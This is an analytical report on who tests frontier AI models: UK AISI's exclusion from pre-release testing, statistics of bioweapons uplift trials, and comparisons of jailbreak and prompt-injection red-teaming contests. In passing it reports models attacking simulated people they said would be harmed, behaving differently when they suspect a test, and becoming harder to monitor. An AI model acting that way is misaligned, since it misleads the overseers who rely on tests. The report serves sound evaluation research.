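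The number of models UK AISI missed is also uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the September events as Anthropic's second refusal within a month, but Stan, writing the same day, names only Mythos 5.1.

Losing access before launch matters because developers can still change a model's safeguards at that stage. In 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers versions from several stages of development, unpublished configurations and internal security information. eWeek reports that their findings influenced the company's defences. A tester who starts after launch can still report a flaw, but customers may be exposed to it while the company works on a fix. British testers could try the public version, Fable 5.1, like any other customer. But its safeguards hid some of what the underlying model could do, which is what a national security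 body most wants to know.

If UK AISI would find half of a model's serious flaws, independently of the other testers, then leaving it out doubles the number of serious flaws that no one finds. The loss is much smaller if UK AISI mostly finds the same flaws as the others.

### The American reason and the British reply

A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models first so it could secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and that it had been the policy for every new frontier model.

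There is a sensible argument for this. A model that finds unknown software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and each additional organisation that has it is another possible source of leaks. Even a close ally may not report everything it finds, since both British and American intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret for their own use. The official's reason was about who gets access first, not whether British testers are reliable, so more vetting in London would not have helped.

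Even if this had long been the policy, it had not previously kept UK AISI from testing Anthropic's models before launch. UK AISI and the US government both helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. The effect of a US-first rule depends on how much time is left after the American agencies finish. Suppose a developer has a model ready 45 days before launch and the US government takes the full 30 days that June's executive order allows. British testers would then have 15 days, or about 11 working days, roughly half of what the EU's code of practice considers appropriate. If the developer launched as soon as the American review ended, British testers would have no time at all. Testing in parallel would give both governments the full period, but the US would lose its head start.

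The Cabinet Office replied that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country can tackle them alone. British and American organisations run much of the same software, so a warning from UK AISI can help defenders in both countries. An attacker can also target British hospitals and banks with a model that only American agencies have tested. This argument is strongest for models on general sale and weaker for Mythos 5.1, which only approved US organisations could use.

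The exclusion also became a political issue in Britain. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports fears that the US government would become the only reviewer of the most advanced AI. In Parliament, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the withheld model. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

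RUSI had warned in June that allies who could lose access to American models overnight would have reason to build their own or to use models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese. Allies that switched would have less influence over the American models that attackers could still use against them.

Within weeks, the White House reportedly reversed course and allowed developers to share models with UK AISI before release again. The Telegraph first reported the change, and the Straits Times carried Reuters' account of that report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, but UK AISI's access to a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 makes the report credible.

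### What UK AISI found in the models it tested

UK AISI's published work shows what kind of findings an exclusion puts at risk.

| Model | Did UK AISI test it before release? | Main published finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Yes | First model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Yes, at least Fable 5's safeguards | Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it attacked were simulated |
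| Mythos 5.1 (September) | No | No pre-release findings |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Yes | Broke into UK AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Not stated for this test | Also broke into that network in every completed run |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | Yes | Considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases |

The Mythos 5 finding came from UK AISI's investigation of a security incident during its own tests in July, after the export order had ended. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Anthropic also analysed the incident separately (AISI, 2026), so the public did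 not depend on British testers alone. If the June order had lasted all summer, UK AISI would not have had the incident with Mythos 5 or been able to make this finding.

Tests of OpenAI's models produced a more urgent warning. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The test exaggerates the danger in some respects because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start.

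Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The result also supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the two models' hacking abilities, which would otherwise have depended more on the company's word. The Commerce Department's testing centre may have reached the same conclusion privately, but its model reports had stopped in June, so the public had no comparable finding from the US government.

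UK AISI published these results on 1 December, about three months after it tested GPT-6 Astra for release. It could perhaps have published them just as soon without early access, if OpenAI had provided a version without safeguards after the launch. Early access is more valuable for privately warning developers and ministers, though outsiders can rarely see whether those warnings changed anything.

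The clearest gap for Mythos 5.1 concerns test awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. In Anthropic's audits, internal signs of test awareness appeared to affect a substantive choice in 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

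For Mythos 5.2, there is also the 96% figure from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The two figures measure different things, since a model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. Together they suggest that Mythos 5.2 suspects a test much more often than the suspicion visibly affects its choices. UK AISI could not make the same measurement on Mythos 5.1 before its release, so the only figure from that stage is the developer's.

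Missing one model also damages comparisons over time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked how easily monitors could catch AI agents doing something undesirable, using UK AISI's pre-deployment tests since May. It found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Such a series is most useful when the same team repeats the same tests on each new model. An American body with different methods could test Mythos 5.1 just as carefully and still leave a gap in the series.

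### Why one excluded model proves little

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that UK AISI is clearly known to have missed, so the peculiarities of that release can't be averaged out across several cases. To show that the exclusion caused harm, someone would need to find a serious flaw in Mythos 5.1 that the other testers overlooked and UK AISI's usual tests would have caught. Mythos 5.2 replaced it after only about ten weeks, which left little time for such a flaw to emerge.

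UK AISI's priorities may also explain some missing findings. It reported results on its hardest network only for OpenAI's models and said it expected to test other companies' models later. That report has no result for Mythos 5.2, even though UK AISI had access to a pre-release version. Some of the findings missing for Mythos 5.1 might therefore have gone unpublished even with full access.

The September exclusion also depended on where testers worked rather than their nationality. UK AISI hires people of almost all nationalities, so an American on its staff would have lost the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before release, while a British researcher at Anthropic probably kept it. The episode is therefore better evidence about losing an experienced foreign institution, with its own methods and equipment, than about losing foreign individuals. The June restriction was closer to a rule about individuals,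 but the general shutdown obscured its effects.

The government's possible motives also complicate the comparison. Just Security notes speculation that the government singled out Anthropic in June, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. If so, Anthropic's dealings with American testers may have been unusual too, and its experience would be a poor guide to how the same rule would affect other developers.

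The largest unknown is what American agencies did with Mythos 5.1. If the Commerce Department's testing centre ran tests much like UK AISI's, the exclusion mainly removed a second opinion and a public report. If it lacked the staff or time, some risks may have gone untested by any government. The centre could help settle this by publishing the kinds of tests it ran and their dates, which would not reveal attack methods.

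## Who takes part in studies of AI and biological weapons risk

All five filters apply at once to research on biological and chemical weapons. Few people have the hands-on skill to judge whether a laboratory plan would work, and AI companies, universities and governments compete for them. The material is hazardous enough to warrant vetting the people who work with it. Some tests use classified information, which rules out nearly all foreigners, and developers keep many results private. A realistic trial requires a biosafety laboratory and weeks of paid time, which few organisations can afford.

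Uplift studies have a further problem, because researchers can't recruit real attackers and have to use students, contractors or PhD biologists instead.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of practical laboratory work ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues advertised for participants around Boston at universities, on social media and at community events (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Recruits could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They also had to be free for four hours every weekday, which may explain why 81% were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing.

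Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off (77 people). They worked without instruction on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who measured the results did not know which group each sample came from.

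| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |

The first row shows no significant difference in the main outcome, which the researchers had specified in advance. With so few successes, the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13% with AI and from 3% to 14% without it.

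AI may have helped people get started. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step, but these results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

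The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. It had no authority over the trial's design.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the participants' chat logs and notebooks to check whether the result could be explained by novices lacking manual skills that a chatbot can't teach. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials for the DNA task, of whom only 12 went on to succeed. But many had ordered both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable approach may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no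 longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore find more uplift.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue more generally that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. (They and Rodriguez's team published through SecureBio, which builds tests of AI's biological abilities and has a professional interest in the question.)

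### What a trial of 150 people can detect

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. They planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The same number of people provides much less information when success is rare.

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

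n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. For a rise from 5% to 10%, this gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 20% | 72 |
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 66 |
| 55.3% | 68.8% | 200 |

The last row uses the rates from the cell-growing task. If the apparent benefit in that task is real, a trial would need about 400 people to have a good chance of confirming it.

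With 75 people per group, a trial would detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% only about 21% of the time. Hong and colleagues estimated that their own study had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their figure is higher because they started from a slightly higher success rate and used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass.

The trial does rule out very large effects. The internet group's completion rate was 6.6%, and multiplying that by the top of the interval, 2.62, gives about 17%. Mid-2025 models therefore almost certainly didn't bring completion near the 40% that the researchers had planned for, but they could have doubled it or lowered it. If they also doubled attackers' success rate, no government would consider the effect negligible.

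A trial would need about 860 people to detect an increase from 5% to 10%. Hong's participants attended 37 sessions on average and spent a total of about 23,000 hours. Participants in the larger trial would spend about 127,000 hours.

Recruitment would be even harder. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of attack planning, run by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, that invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants. At that rate, finding 860 people would take over 11,000 invitations. If participants also needed a clearance, and one invitee in ten had one, it would take over 110,000. If they also had to be experienced virologists, there would almost certainly be too few.

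Better measurement can partly make up for having few participants. Recording how far each person gets gives more information than recording only whether they finish. Testing the same people with and without AI removes differences in ability between groups, although participants may learn from the first attempt.

### Novices and virologists at a computer

AI helped much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 biology novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI over two months. Most of these ten were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one coding task.

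Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Some participants had tested AI models before, so ordinary novices might gain less. The advantage disappeared on a virology design task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. The researchers suspect that having the paper removed the need to search the literature, where AI would have helped.

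Some of the questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 benchmark on solving practical problems in virology laboratories. Dozens of PhD-level virologists contributed to its original 322 questions. Virologists who had not seen the questions then answered those in their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet, but not AI or help from colleagues.

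| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices, internet only | 5% |
| Virologists, internet only | 22% |
| Novices with mid-2025 AI | 28% |
| OpenAI's o3 alone (2025) | 44% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone (September 2026) | 58% |

OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists. The Mythos 5.1 score comes from Anthropic, which used an updated version of the test. Not all published scores are comparable, because some developers leave out the questions with images. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Beam evaluation used only the 107 questions that need no images, out of 279 in the full benchmark.

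The virologists could have scored low even if they were right about most of the biology. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct one. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). Under the same assumptions, a score of 58% corresponds to about 90% accuracy per statement, so the model still outperforms the experts, but by less than the headline scores suggest.

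### Trials by AI developers

Early trials were small and found little benefit from AI. In 2024, the research organisation RAND compared 15 teams planning attacks with and without AI and found no significant difference. OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students the same year and found at most a mild benefit. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed an uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Anthropic's trial used groups of 8 to 10 people contracted from the recruitment companies SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans.

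Amazon's study with Nemesys was much larger. Gupta and colleagues recruited through professors, student mailing lists and social media, then checked each registrant's background by hand. For the biology part, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a biology degree. The researchers reasoned that people with no training couldn't act on a model's advice, and that people with a lot of training could plan an attack without it. Participants spent six hours writing a plan with either an unreleased model or a search engine, and some returned to revise their plans with the model.

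The model provided "material uplift" only for radiological weapons, and biology was the least worrying area. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model passed a repeat test. But the study split its 527 participants among four types of weapon. For biology plans written from scratch, it compared 49 people who had the model with 90 who didn't, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

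Anthropic used people with more training when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It asked PhD-level biologists with no weapons expertise to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Six had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders checked the protocols for 18 errors, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Participants averaged 4.3 of these errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

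Comparing groups of 6 and 12 can reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.4 standard deviations or more (2.8 × √(1/6 + 1/12)). Mythos Preview's advantage over the internet was large enough to be statistically significant. A smaller improvement from one model to the next could go unnoticed, and such an improvement might be the first sign that models are approaching a danger threshold.

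### Who stands in for whom

Studies often recruit novices because developers worry that AI will give dangerous abilities to people who lack them. But the five cases of suspected misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 all involved scientists. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes what they did as research that could have supported weapons work. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* goes further and calls it weapons development. Five cases can't establish what a typical attacker is like, partly because a company may notice a scientist's technical questions more easily than a beginner's vague ones. Still, they suggest that trials should not leave out scientists.

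People with some training may also gain more from AI. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that basic university biology helps users ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped with the cell-growing task, but nearly all their participants were beginners. If the review is right, Amazon's upper limit on training excluded some of the people AI would help most.

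The table gives the likely direction of bias in the measured uplift, meaning the difference that AI makes.

| Stand-in | Person of interest | Likely bias | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete novice | Attacker with some training | Too low | Novices ask vaguer questions and miss wrong advice |
| Student | Expert | Too high on written tasks, possibly too low in a laboratory | Students have more to learn, but follow bad advice that ruins practical work |
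| Cleared weapons specialist | Outsider | Too low | The specialist already knows much of what AI could add |
| Experienced AI tester | Ordinary user | Too high | The tester knows how to get good answers from a model |
| Participant with a few hours | Attacker with months | Unclear | Extra time helps people with and without AI |

The trial by Hong and colleagues could understate how much AI helps a trained attacker and also overstate how often a lone beginner would succeed. The researchers gave their novices a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, so these novices probably completed more tasks than novices working alone would have.

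Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview illustrate the difficulty with using experts in these studies. Several experts independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that such users may simply not notice its mistakes.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether generalists can replace specialists. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, designed defences against an imaginary crop disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three with generalists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Developers short of specialists could therefore use generalists with AI for some planning exercises. But the specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged, and a safety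 test depends on catching such omissions. Five teams are also too few to settle whether generalists can replace specialists.

Researchers do not agree on who counts as an expert. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological tasks that involve writing code, used biology PhDs with at least two years of programming experience. It acknowledges that other kinds of experts would score differently, and that the coding format may have understated what its experts could do. A poor choice of experts makes the human baseline too low, so a model appears to overtake experts sooner than it really does.

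### Who grades the answers

Hong and colleagues could measure success with laboratory instruments. When participants write a plan for an attack, nobody can safely test it, so experts have to estimate whether it would work.

Amazon's study used 67 expert judges. At least two technical experts and two operational experts, who knew about terrorism or policing, scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used AI. If two judges differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or 30 percentage points on a probability, another judge joined them.

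The technical and operational experts still disagreed widely about biological plans written with AI. On average, the technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, and the operational experts put it at 19.6%. The study set its danger threshold at 4% and used the lower of the two averages, so the plans fell below the threshold. With only operational experts as judges, the plans would have scored almost five times the threshold. The result on this measure therefore depended on whom the researchers could hire, although it is reasonable to give technical experts the deciding say here because they know more about whether the biology would work.

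Experts have also overestimated novices. Before Hong's trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. A grader who makes similar mistakes about written plans would overestimate both the danger and AI's contribution to it, and nobody would discover the error without a practical trial.

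Small panels make disagreement harder to interpret. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The median is 3, but a fourth expert who also gave it a 0 would have lowered it to 1.5.

A small panel can also miss a rare but important judgement. Suppose one in ten suitable experts would recognise that a model had provided a crucial insight. A panel of three would have a 27% chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of twelve 72%. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for top ratings from at least a third of the experts, with a minimum of three. Its two chemical weapons experts could not have met that minimum by themselves.

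An outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare specialists needed for a novel weapon, but notes that this judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts. It also criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of its chemical and biological claims, although outsiders examined other risks. UK AISI might have been able to provide one, but it had no access to the model before release.

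Even a panel of experts can fail to solve some tasks. Anthropic gave each task in a bioinformatics benchmark to as many as five experts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that 76 tasks had at least one expert solution and 23 had none. Anthropic could not say whether those 23 were impossible or just very hard, and a larger or different panel might have solved some of them.

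### How DualChem found its chemists

CAISSI obtained chemistry expertise through a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the resulting benchmark, DualChem. The government chose the subject, experts curated 600 questions about ordinary chemistry that could also have harmful uses, and evaluators with PhD-level training reviewed the questions. The partnership gave CAISSI, which wasn't hiring, access to more chemists than it employed.

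Scale tested about 30 models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was differed considerably from the experts'. How serious this flaw is depends partly on how well the chemists agreed with one another, since a model can't match the ratings of experts who disagree.

CAISSI and Scale published this first benchmark 20 months after announcing their partnership in February 2025, so using a contractor did not make the work quick. They keep the questions private, which makes the test harder for other chemists to check. Scale isn't fully independent of developers, because Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025.

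### Contractors with unfiltered models

Hiring through outside companies can also weaken vetting. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and exchanged about 133 million messages with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's August risk report. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many vendors' checks could not have stopped even an attacker with basic training. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer.

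Anthropic later searched the conversations with one of its models. Staff read 62 flagged transcripts that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the model having flagged the right conversations. In a separate incident, a few contractors used a stolen access key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biological filters.

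Most of the 50,000 people didn't need an unfiltered model to compare answers, so working filters would have removed most of the danger without excluding anyone. Testing for weapons risks does require an unfiltered model, but far fewer people do it, so a developer can vet each one carefully.

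## Experiments that compare one group of testers with another

The biology trials compared people who had access to AI with people who didn't. Other studies had different groups examine the same system or outputs, but in almost all of them something besides the people also differed between the groups.

### Invited testers and an open challenge

In early 2025 Anthropic published results from an invited group's tests of a new safeguard, then opened a version of it to the public. The safeguard is a set of separate AI models, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers. Both groups looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions.

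*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the invited test. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports the results of the public challenge.

| | Invited test | Open challenge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 183 active | 339 |
| Duration | About two months | Seven days |
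| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | Immediate automated grading |
| Rewards offered | Up to $15,000 per report | $10,000 and $20,000 for the first to succeed, announced on the third day |
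| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Passed every question | No report | Four participants |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |

The open group did better, but the difference in universal jailbreaks could easily be luck. If testers find one every 3,700 hours on average, a group that works for 4,720 hours will find none about 28% of the time (e^−1.28).

The open group also had an easier task. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic grader gave participants much quicker feedback than a real attacker would get. Participants also had fewer questions to answer, all in one field, and could read Sharma and colleagues' paper, which described what had worked best in the invited test. The safeguard was probably less strict, because the prototype in the invited test would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude and Anthropic had since built versions that refused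 far less.

The clearest advantage of the open challenge was speed. It gathered almost as many hours of testing in a week as the invited test did in two months, although each person contributed less (about 11 hours, compared with 26). No one passed all eight questions until the sixth day, so a five-day challenge would have made the safeguard look unbroken. The invited testers did find a different kind of serious flaw, a fault in the surrounding software that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. At first this looked like a universal jailbreak.

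The headcounts aren't quite comparable either. Sharma and colleagues counted someone as active after 15 queries and three blocks, while the 339 people counted in the open challenge had all passed the first question, so more than 339 may have tried. Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), counted only queries from people whom the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time. Its testers spent over 1,700 hours on eight questions without finding a universal jailbreak. Fewer hours or a newer safeguard could explain that result, so it doesn't show which way of recruiting testers works better.

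### What happened in two large public contests

Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, has organised larger public tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports one contest, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports its successor. UK AISI sponsored both, along with several developers.

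| | March–April 2025 | Successor, reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Successes per participant | About 31 | About 19 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Participants broke every model in both contests. The success rates per attempt were very similar, but the contests used different models, tasks and definitions of success, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Neither contest had a second group of testers to compare with the public.

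Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results of the second contest. They also identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes. A single person supplied every example in each of four families, including the largest, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Nine people contributed to the fifth.

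If a filter had randomly removed half the participants, each of the four families would have had a 50% chance of disappearing, and all four would have survived only about 6% of the time. The fifth would have disappeared about one time in 500. These figures assume that nobody else would have found the missing attacks, which is probably too pessimistic, since participants may have built on techniques already well known. Still, the largest family contained 63 attacks, all from one person, so the number of attacks found is a poor guide to how many people could have found them.

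Successes in the second contest also grew roughly in line with attempts instead of levelling off. Many of them reused an approach that had already worked, so this isn't strong evidence that more testers keep finding new flaws. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of people who attacked a model and its rate of failure. This is weak evidence that the number of testers doesn't matter, because most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, which is a narrow range.

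Open contests can supply testers to a body with strict hiring rules. CAISI could employ only US citizens, but it helped analyse the second contest and received the full data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says such contests are valuable because human attackers keep adapting, while fixed tests go out of date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says Gray Swan ran the contest again several times in 2026 and then launched a three-week bounty, which the report calls the largest challenge of its kind so far. These contests cover released models and a few unreleased ones in simulated settings, but they can't easily include classified threats or models without safeguards.

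### Testing by people from nine Asian countries

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the US non-profit Humane Intelligence organised a contest in late 2024 to look for cultural bias in four models. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), one group of 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine countries, spent half a day testing in Singapore. A second group of 308 people from seven countries took part online over twelve days.

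Trained annotators accepted 60% of the outputs that the specialists flagged (1,335 of 2,209) and 61% of those that the online group flagged (1,887 of 3,104), so the specialists did not have a lower rate of false reports. The specialists did find more accepted outputs per person, about 25 compared with 6. But they were testing together at a scheduled event, whereas online participants could log in for five minutes and leave, so expertise may not explain the gap.

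Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the specialists' accepted outputs, and English for the rest. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but accepts that the testers' language skills influenced the result. Someone who thinks in Thai will come up with more Thai prompts. The figure is a share of successes, not a success rate, so it can't show how much of the result is due to weaker safeguards and how much to testers writing more prompts in regional languages.

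The contest is more informative about the kinds of bias people noticed. Local specialists chose the categories that mattered most in their countries, adding caste in India and physical appearance in South Korea. They also found that flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, exposed bias especially well. A tester who looks only for insults would miss that bias. A standard English-language test built around American social groups is also unlikely to include a question that depends on knowing how Indians infer caste.

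Local testers are not necessarily typical of the people in their country, however. The six participants from Japan came from two universities, a national research centre, the Japanese AI Safety Institute and an industry association, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). They knew Japanese culture well, but may have missed problems that a farm worker or a teenager would have noticed.

### The same testers in two languages

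IMDA used a stronger design in January 2026. More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract hidden information from seven simulated apps. They attempted the same tasks in English and a regional language, one after the other, so differences in skill between testers mattered much less. An app either revealed the information or didn't, so nobody had to decide whether an answer was offensive. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the success rate for four broad kinds of attack.

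| Kind of weakness | English | Regional languages, average |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to recognise what the user intends | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Sensitivity to how the text is written | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Giving way to social or cultural norms | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Letting the user's framing override the rules | 46.3% | 47.3% |

The second row shows a large difference, and the last shows almost none. English was the weaker language in the third row, so switching to a regional language doesn't always make an app easier to break. The regional figures are averages over very different languages, so they could hide serious weaknesses in a few of them.

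Testers did the same tasks in both halves, so what they learned in the first could have affected their results in the second. The apps ran on two fairly small models with downloadable weights, one from Google and one from AI Singapore, and the language gap might be smaller with a leading commercial model.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one participant tested the same app in English and Khmer. The English version withheld information through 58 techniques over 1.09 hours, while the Khmer version disclosed it immediately in response to a simple question. This is one selected case, but an English-only test would have rated the flaw as much harder to exploit. Vietnamese testers finished their easy tasks within half an hour, then tried Vietnamese prompts on apps set up for other regional languages. The prompts were much less effective there, and IMDA concluded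 that each language has its own weaknesses. Adding a Vietnamese speaker to an English-speaking team would therefore not make up for the lack of a Khmer speaker.

These experiments are about language more than nationality. A US citizen fluent in Khmer could have run the same tests. But a US citizenship rule still excludes most Khmer speakers, and those it allows may know less about how people in Phnom Penh currently speak or what they use chatbots for.

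### What translated tests miss

Developers could translate a good English test instead of recruiting speakers of many languages. The network of government AI testing institutes examined how far translation can replace recruiting them. Its first summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), covered whether test results change with the language used. The full account is *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), published under the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

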